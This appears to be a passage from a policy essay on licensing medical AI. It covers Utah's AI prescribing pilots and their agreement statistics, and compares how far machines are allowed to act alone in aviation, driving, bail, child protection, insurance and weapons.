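Wachter and Emanuel disagree about whether physicians should stay in the loop, but together with Bergman they have proposed that clinical AI be licensed as well as tested. Their agreement suggests that a licence can suit both sides, since it offers Emanuel a legal route to autonomous AI and Wachter a way to withhold autonomy until a system has earned it.

Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania wants common standards for deciding when AI is ready to practise medicine. He told ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions* (2026) that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, describes a model that state officials are considering.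 The FDA would evaluate a system's training, the state would monitor the system through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce the rules from then on.

A doctor's licence covers nearly all of medicine, partly because someone who has passed the exams and finished a residency can usually recognise when a case is beyond her. There is less reason to assume that a language model can do this, so a licence for AI should probably name the task and the patients. It should probably also name the software version, because an update can change the model while its name stays the same.

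Suspending a program would stop its fault everywhere at once, an advantage over suspending a doctor, which protects only her own patients. But every clinic that relied on the program would lose it, so regulators might hesitate to use the power.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is already running the kind of staged test that a digital residency would involve. Under Utah Code (2024), the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a company to suspend, for a limited time, particular rules that might impede the use of AI. The agency that regulates the field must also agree.

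Doctronic's agreement with Utah covers renewals of existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The company and the state signed it in October 2025 and announced the pilot in January 2026. The signed text is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026).

A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software compares this with a national database of prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working. It either renews the prescription or passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a human at any point.

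The agreement set three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal after the software has issued it.
3. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The software advises during phase one and makes decisions autonomously from phase two, but a physician's name appears on the prescription throughout. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes this physician as an accountable practitioner behind every order, and professional licensing standards as "untouched". But in the signed agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on professional conduct against a provider who relies on Doctronic's AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with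 the patient. Patients can still sue, but the state has agreed not to discipline the physician merely for lending her name, an arrangement that from phase two is close to nominal review.

### What the 91% agreement means

Before the pilot had results, the state pointed to data from Doctronic in which the AI's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. Critics objected that the finding had not been peer-reviewed, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The figure probably comes from a company study of 500 urgent-care video visits, which Doctronic cited in its proposal. The AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of those visits, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Treating urgent-care patients is a different task from renewing a blood pressure drug for someone whose kidney function may have changed.

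In May 2026, the state published a lower figure from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, they wanted more information first, such as laboratory results.

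The 91% is accurate but covers only the renewals that the AI recommended. Physicians considered 69% of its escalations appropriate and the other 31% too cautious. If those shares apply to all the escalated cases, physicians and AI agreed in about 85% of cases overall:

(0.72 × 0.91) + (0.28 × 0.69) ≈ 0.85

In about 9% of all cases, the AI was more cautious than the physician, which delays the patient somewhat. The more worrying disagreements were the roughly 6% of cases in which the AI would have renewed a drug when the physician wanted more information, because renewing it could harm the patient.

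A second physician then reviewed those disputed renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, for 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. This count is generous because the second opinion could only raise the figure. Nobody reports seeking a second opinion on the 91% that the first physician approved, where a second physician might have objected.

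According to the state's slides, reviewers also agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a fair reason not to expect 100% agreement, but it does not show how often the AI was right, because two physicians who disagree about a renewal cannot both be right.

The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. They judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem and the software did not uncover it, the physician had no reason to disagree. The state has started an independent evaluation, which would be most useful if the evaluators looked at patients' full medical records.

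### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision that requires someone to reassess the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. The board had learned of the pilot only after it began. Its head, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, told ABC News that the state's message was "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it".

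The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The department called the board's role advisory and said the pilot would continue because a physician still reviewed every renewal, so it already met the standard of care.

That is a good defence of phase one, but phase one exists to decide whether to remove the review that makes it safe. The board's objection applies mainly to what comes afterwards. The state had better arguments available, namely that it can cancel the agreement at any time and that a tool moves to the next phase only with the state's approval.

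The board's members and other critics did change the pilot. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepted that missing records matter most in long-term treatment. A database of filled prescriptions may not show failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy or a hospital's advice to stop a drug. But the office decided against requiring access to full records, because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and many would be shut out. Doctronic would instead encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit.

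The memo also makes the fair point that, in ordinary practice, a doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of renewals with little review of each, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without a doctor's authorisation. If so, human review of renewals is often nominal, and Doctronic's questions may be more thorough.

The memo is less consistent about risk. It relies on the drug list excluding medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but also proposes requiring recent laboratory results for two drugs that were on the list, the blood thinner apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list and the malpractice disclaimer from Doctronic's terms of service. The state has since dropped flecainide and the headache drug butalbital, and set up a working group with the board.

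It also changed the rule for leaving phase one. A group of medicines now advances only after 250 prescriptions within that group, instead of 250 across all medicines. Under the old rule, physicians could have reviewed 240 renewals of cholesterol and blood pressure drugs and only 10 of blood thinners, and the software could then have renewed blood thinners on its own.

It is unsettled whether the FDA also has authority over the pilot. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, while some experts think the software is a device that the FDA should oversee. The executives would not tell ABC News whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

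### A first prescription without a prescriber

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began piloting an app that goes further by diagnosing acne and prescribing for patients who have no existing prescription. Patients scan their faces and describe their medical history, and the software scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay (2026). The app costs about $5 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical visit to a dermatologist.

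The software can make more mistakes when starting a treatment than when renewing one, but these treatments are much less dangerous. Their usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The software must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18 or pregnant, has severe acne, or meets certain other conditions, which the state calls hard stops. It cannot prescribe pills. The state says it is less willing to run a test when the harm from a wrong answer would be worse and less reversible, so it began first prescriptions with low-risk treatments.

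Nolla's human review also decreases in three stages. The table compares these stages with those for Doctronic and Legion Health. The Utah Department of Commerce describes an agreement under which Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric medicines.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewals | Psychiatric renewals | First acne prescriptions |
| Reviewed before issue | 250 prescriptions per group of medicines | 250 requests | 100 patients |
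| Reviewed after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Reviewed after that | 5–10% monthly | Random monthly sample | At least 10% monthly |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fail both of the other companies' tests. Its 97% rate, which counts approval by either physician as agreement, would pass Nolla's test but fail Legion's. Whoever defines "agreement" can therefore decide whether a tool passes, so the state should set the definition before the results arrive.

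Utah learned from the dispute over Doctronic. Nolla met with the licensing board before winning approval, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews. In the first stage, two Utah physicians must approve each prescription, as Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* also reports. Any severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours and returns the whole system to full review.

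John Whyte of the AMA told the Los Angeles Times that an AI practising alone should meet the same high standards as people, but he doubted these tools could. Nolla claims that its system agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. Its medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those cases could be better evidence than the first 100 patients, but only if outsiders can check them.

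### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that Nolla's first stage ends without one serious event. If serious events happen independently at a true rate p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

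| Cases without a serious event | 95% upper bound on the true rate | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3% | 90% |
| 250 (Doctronic's first phase, per group) | 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250 (250 and then 1,000) | 0.24% | 29% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Almost zero |

After 100 cases without a serious event, the true rate of such events could still be as high as 3 in 100, and after 500, 6 in 1,000. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would probably produce no serious events in 500 cases, but it would mean 100 in every 100,000 prescriptions. That rate is unlikely for acne cream, given the decades doctors have spent prescribing it, but plausible for blood thinners.

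The bound also assumes that someone notices every serious event. In the first stage, physicians should stop bad prescriptions before they do harm, so the state has to count the serious errors physicians caught rather than injured patients. Later, a patient may bleed weeks after a renewal and go to a hospital whose staff don't know about the pilot. If reviews and reports capture only half of the serious events, the bound after 500 cases doubles to 1.2%.

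The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that about three months into Doctronic's pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported any serious safety incident. A physician was still approving every renewal, so this is little evidence of how safely the AI would act alone. The company's analyses are more relevant, and they rated disagreements between the AI and physicians as no worse than "minor-to-moderate" risk. The report also describes weaknesses that outside testers found when they deliberately tried to misuse the system, and acknowledges that there was not yet robust evidence of benefit.

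A system's clean record also applies only to the version that produced it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, because physicians had found many of its escalations too cautious. That might well be an improvement, but the newly approved patients would be those the old version would have escalated as too risky, so the earlier approvals would provide little evidence about them.

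Agreement rates are imprecise in small samples too. If physicians agree with 95 of Nolla's first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could be between about 89% and 98%. A system with a true rate of 92% would reach 95% about 18% of the time.

The final stage is the weakest at finding rare errors. If the software issues 2,000 prescriptions a month and makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000, it makes about 24 such errors a year. Physicians who check a random 10% would expect to see two or three. They would find more by also sampling the riskiest cases, such as patients taking many drugs, and by checking every patient's hospital records.

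None of the stages has a comparison group, so even a very low rate of serious events could not show whether the AI was safer than the doctors it replaced. Utah could randomly assign patients to AI or ordinary renewal and compare hospital admissions. Detecting a difference between 1 and 2 serious events per 1,000 patients would take roughly 24,000 people in each group, far more than any of the pilots includes. Several states together could find enough patients, because renewals make up about 80% of all medication activity, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

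## How the answer differs across domains

Utah let software prescribe acne creams before considering riskier first prescriptions, because a wrong cream rarely does lasting harm. Seven features of a decision should affect how far a machine may act alone, and one is how easily someone can undo an error. Pilots, judges, welfare offices, insurers and armies have had to deal with some of these features.

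| Feature | Easier to let a machine act alone | Stronger case for a human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the answer | People soon learn whether the decision was right | They learn years later, or never |
| Undoing an error | Someone can correct it cheaply | The harm is permanent |
| Time | There are only seconds to act | A person has time to examine the case |
| Stability | New cases resemble those used in testing | Conditions keep changing |
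| Manipulation | Nobody gains by deceiving the machine | An opponent can feed it false inputs |
| Goal | People agree on what counts as a right decision | They disagree |
| Incentives | Whoever gains from automation also pays for its errors | Somebody else bears the errors |

The risk of permanent harm is a weaker reason to have a person decide than it seems. If a surgeon chooses the wrong operation in 5% of cases and a machine in 2%, the machine's advantage matters more because an operation can't be reversed. Permanence favours a person mainly when the error rates are uncertain, because learning them from real mistakes would do too much harm, or when the person can add a pause or an independent check.

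A single feature can decide the answer, so a hospital or court can't simply count how many fall on each side. A lack of time alone can rule out human approval. A dispute about the goal can make even a very accurate machine unsuitable, because accuracy at one goal doesn't show that the goal is right.

### Collision warnings in the air

Airliners carry a Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. It follows written rules rather than learned ones, but crews face the same question of whether to obey it. At cruising height, it warns of traffic when a possible collision is 48 seconds away. At 35 seconds it issues an advisory such as "climb" or "descend", and the computers on the two aircraft coordinate so that the planes move in opposite directions. Each crew should be climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute within five seconds, without first asking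 air traffic control.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reports that, 43 seconds before the collision, a controller in Zurich told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the planes' collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued a "climb" advisory to the Russian crew and a "descend" advisory to the DHL crew. The Russian copilot pointed out the climb advisory, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

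The planes collided at 34,890 feet, so the DHL plane had descended about 1,100 feet. If the Russian crew had ignored both instructions and stayed level, the DHL plane would probably have passed safely beneath them.

The crew had a reason to trust the controller. Their aircraft's manual treated air traffic control as the most important safeguard and TCAS as an additional aid, whereas the DHL crew's manual clearly required pilots to follow TCAS. German investigators concluded that both crews had followed their own procedures and listed contradictory rules among the causes. The accident is therefore weak evidence that people judge machines badly, and better evidence that someone must decide before an emergency which instruction takes priority.

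The controller also had less information than the machine. He did not know that TCAS had instructed the DHL crew to descend, and he was busy at another screen when they reported it 13 seconds before the collision. He was working alone, moving between two radar screens ten feet apart, while maintenance had shut down the visual conflict alert and the telephones. A controller in Karlsruhe, the other human backup, had seen the danger and tried three times to call him but could not get through.

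Many crews still do not fly the advisories correctly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organisation, measured compliance using radar recordings from core European airspace. FlightGlobal reports that the study covered 1,184 advisories lasting at least eight seconds. After eight seconds, crews were following only 38% of them correctly and were moving in the opposite direction in 33%. Most advisories were instructions to level off rather than climb or descend, and the study could not determine how much the errors reduced safety. Airbus promotes a function that uses the autopilot and flight director to help crews follow the advisories, which leaves less room for pilot error.

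Pilots can still contribute when they have information that TCAS lacks. Muntean's *Planes receive mysterious false midair collision alerts near Reagan National Airport* reports that several crews landing near Washington in March 2025 received alerts when no other aircraft were nearby. Excellent visibility let the pilots assess the situation and land safely, according to the University of Genoa's *Serious vulnerabilities discovered in the anti-collision system of airliners*. FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reports that a senator blamed tests of counter-drone equipment, but the Secret Service denied running any that day. Deliberate interference is also possible in principle, since CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has warned of weaknesses that would let an attacker disrupt TCAS.

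Those pilots could not have told a false alert from a real one in thick cloud. Obeying would still have been the better rule, because an unnecessary climb usually does little harm and ignoring a real alert can kill everyone on board.

### Driverless cars

Nobody can approve each turn of a steering wheel, so the realistic options are a human driver, a machine, or a machine with a person watching. Watching is hard to do well. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while its safety operator was looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to predict her path. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company.

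Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crash rates over 56.7 million miles of this driving with estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury, though this figure has wide uncertainty because such crashes are rare. In the company's update, which covers 127 million miles through September 2025, the reduction was about 90%. Waymo produced both comparisons, but outsiders can check much of the crash count because the company must report crashes to the US regulator.

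Death rates take longer to measure. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. By the rule of three, a company would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was lower, and more if any deaths occurred.

This is still better evidence about autonomous decisions than exists in medicine. People usually know at once when a crash happens, while a missed cancer may go undetected for years. Records of human drivers also provide a benchmark. The comparison applies only to the places and weather in which the cars have driven, so good results in Phoenix are weak evidence of how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis snowstorm.

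### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

US bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared judges with an algorithm, which the parole study of supposedly hungry judges did not do. The bail study covered 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm recommended release or detention based on facts such as the defendant's age and criminal record. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

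The judges and the algorithm are hard to compare for two reasons. A judge who jails more people will see less misconduct even if she judges risk badly, and nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, and used the court's near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate the missing outcomes. Since lenient and strict judges receive similar defendants, the people a lenient judge releases give an idea of what those jailed by a strict judge would have done.

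The judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct among people released, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended, by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10%, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

Those six are an important exception, but a court would struggle to pick them out in advance. They resembled their colleagues in political affiliation and years of experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a violent offence while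 on release.

The study tested quick decisions. Judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. A judge who spent an hour with the defendant and a lawyer might learn more that would justify an override.

The law in this city gave judges an unusually narrow goal, to release most defendants while limiting misconduct. That makes a fair comparison possible, but it does not settle what the goal should be. An arrest is not proof of a crime, and police make arrests more readily in some neighbourhoods than in others. The algorithm can rank defendants by risk, but a legislature or court still has to decide how much risk justifies jailing someone who has not been convicted.

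Judges also receive lopsided feedback. A judge may see her name in the news if someone she released commits a murder, but she never learns which of the people she jailed would have stayed out of trouble. An algorithm's recommendation may shield her from blame. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, apparently because they changed what judges risked by being lenient.

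Public scrutiny does not fix this problem in the courts. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct barely changed, and the judges returned to their usual practice soon after the election.

### Child-protection screeners and faulty scores

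A better case for human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20 using public records. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home was high enough, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

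The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong values into the tool, often zeros in place of real records. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked whether call workers had followed the wrong ones. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, call workers sent almost 60% of those whose score was too low for investigation, compared with about 30% of the rest. Social workers then offered services in more than half of the investigated cases whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases. The call workers had apparently noticed real risk that the displayed scores did not reflect.

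The workers were worse at resisting false alarms. They investigated 57% of the reports that the tool wrongly told them to investigate, compared with 66% of all the reports it told them to investigate. Some of their decisions to overrule the tool may have been reasonable, because the score measured only one of the things they had to consider.

The bail judges were mostly disagreeing with an algorithm that worked as designed, so they had to predict behaviour better than it could. The call workers were using a tool with bad data, but they had the correct records on another system. People may be much better at noticing that a machine has the wrong facts than at outpredicting it when it has the right ones. A radiologist, for example, could notice that a scan belongs to another patient even if she finds fewer bleeds than the software.

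De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers had also learned to screen calls before the tool arrived. New staff who had always worked with a score might not know what to look for in the records. The study could not test this because it relied on an accident, not an experiment. It also judged most decisions against the corrected score, which is only a prediction of what will happen to a child.

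### Who gains when an insurer says no

When an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a treatment, it saves money and the patient bears the consequences. The main worry about automating these decisions is that insurers will tolerate errors that save them money, more than that the software will be inaccurate.

Adding a doctor does not remove this conflict of interest if the insurer also pays the doctor. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At five minutes each, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours instead of about 100. Cigna replied that its software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that nobody was denied care because the reviews took place after treatment. A patient could still be left with the bill, and a doctor's name on the refusal would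 suggest that someone had considered her case.

California responded to the wider problem with Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025. Under the law, insurers may use AI, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the patient's own history and her doctor's recommendation, and 1.2 seconds is not enough time to do this.

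The law requires a person only for refusals, so insurers can approve care automatically. This is sensible because a wrong refusal can damage the patient's health, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, so the insurer already has a reason to avoid wrong approvals. But a clinician with a target for refusals could still accept the software's recommendations after a quick look at the file, so the rule needs audits of how long reviews take and how often appeals succeed.

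Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, is testing a similar arrangement with a stronger financial incentive. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot began in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should pay for certain procedures that officials consider prone to waste, such as some knee operations and nerve stimulators. A clinician must review each recommendation to refuse payment, but the companies earn a share of the money they save Medicare.

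Suppose a company keeps 10% of the savings from the care it refuses, and a procedure costs $5,000. Every refusal that stands earns the company $500, whether or not the patient needed the procedure. If one wrongly refused patient in ten appeals and wins, the company still makes an average of $450 from each wrong refusal. If audits caught one wrong refusal in ten, the fine for each one caught would have to exceed $4,500 to make such refusals unprofitable. Medicare plans audits and adjusts payments for quality, so the incentive depends on how strictly it does both. Paying a fixed fee for each review would more directly remove the incentive to refuse care.

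### Nuclear warnings and autonomous weapons

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He was right, and the satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for launches.

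His reasoning also makes statistical sense. Suppose a surprise attack had a 1 in 100,000 chance on any given day, and the system raised a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Even if it never missed a real attack, an alarm would be about 100 times as likely to be false as true.

Petrov's judgement is famous partly because it was correct, and one success does not show how often officers would be right. The stronger reason to keep people in charge of nuclear launches is that nobody can test a machine in that role. There is no record of real nuclear attacks to train it on or check it against, an enemy may try to deceive it, and a mistaken launch could kill millions. Unlike the Überlingen crew, Petrov had minutes to decide and could compare the alarm with radar.

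In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was a useful political signal, but it set up no inspections. It also allows control that is only nominal, because a president who has six minutes to decide and sees only an AI system's assessment may do little more than approve it.

Countries agree even less about conventional weapons. Lethal autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that whoever activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. The law of war requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm disproportionate to the military gain. Machines may get better at distinguishing a tank from a bus, which is partly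 a recognition problem, but weighing civilian deaths against a military advantage is a moral judgement on which even careful commanders disagree.

The features do not support the same rule for every weapon. A ship's defences may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and destroying a missile over open sea puts few people at risk. A drone searching a town for people to attack often has time to wait for a commander's decision, and its operators may never find out whether the people it killed were fighters. The enemy has strong reason to deceive both systems, but a deceived drone could attack civilians.

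The Red Cross similarly wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restricts others, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed negotiations.

The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention's 128 member states instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Because decisions require consensus, a single country could have blocked a decision.

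Incentives help explain the result. An army that removes human approval may gain speed and lose fewer soldiers, while civilians elsewhere suffer the harm from many of the errors. No army can safely assume that its opponents will slow down too. This is a reason for common rules, but it also makes the strongest armies reluctant to accept them.

### Four medical decisions

Medicine contains differences nearly as large as those between these fields.

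| Feature | Breast screening | Emergency triage | Repeat prescriptions | End-of-life choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the right answer emerges | Months or years later | Usually within days | Days to months later, if someone links the harm to the drug | Often never |
| Undoing an error | Sometimes possible at the next screening | Sometimes impossible | Usually possible, with exceptions such as a severe bleed | Impossible once the patient has died |
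| Time for a person | Days | Minutes | Days | Usually days |
| Stability | Fairly high, until the equipment or software changes | Low during an outbreak | High for the drug, lower for the patient's health | Low, since each case differs |
| Reason to deceive the machine | Little | Patients may exaggerate to be seen sooner | Some patients may hide facts to get a drug | Relatives may have interests of their own |
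| Agreement on the goal | High, apart from the threshold | High | High | Low |
| Who gains and who bears the errors | The programme saves staff time, and women bear missed cancers | The hospital shortens its queue, and patients bear delays | The clinic and patient both save time, but the patient bears side effects | A hospital or insurer may save money, and the patient loses time alive |

Breast screening is a reasonable place to try letting software clear the lowest-risk scans alone, but a programme might not learn of its first mistakes until women develop symptoms. By then, the software may have cleared many thousands more scans. The programme would need to link its records to cancer registries from the start, and pay for that before making any savings.

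Triage gives a nurse little time, but she can see the patient, who may look much sicker than the notes suggest. A hospital could use the same asymmetry as California's insurance law by letting software move a patient up the queue on its own, while only a nurse or doctor could move him down or send him home. Each patient who moves up makes others wait longer. If the software moved up half the waiting room, the sickest patients would gain nothing, so the hospital would have to limit how often the software could do this.

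The rules for repeat prescriptions should vary with the drug and the patient. Autonomous renewal is better suited to a statin for a patient whose health has not changed than to a blood thinner for someone with failing kidneys, because there is more room to correct a mistake with the statin. The Utah pilots now separate medicines by group for this reason. As in Allegheny County, a person with access to the full record may notice a fact the system lacks, even if she is no better at applying the prescribing rules.

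Decisions to stop life support are the least suited to autonomous action. Patients and families disagree about what makes life worth prolonging, and no later outcome shows whether they chose correctly.

Even a machine's estimate of a patient's chance of recovery is hard to check if doctors stop treatment. Suppose software predicts that 100 patients with severe brain injuries will die, and doctors take 90 of them off life support. All 90 die, as do 8 of the 10 who remain on it. The software appears to have been right about 98 of the 100 patients. But if the 90 would have done as well as the other 10, about 18 of them would have survived with treatment.
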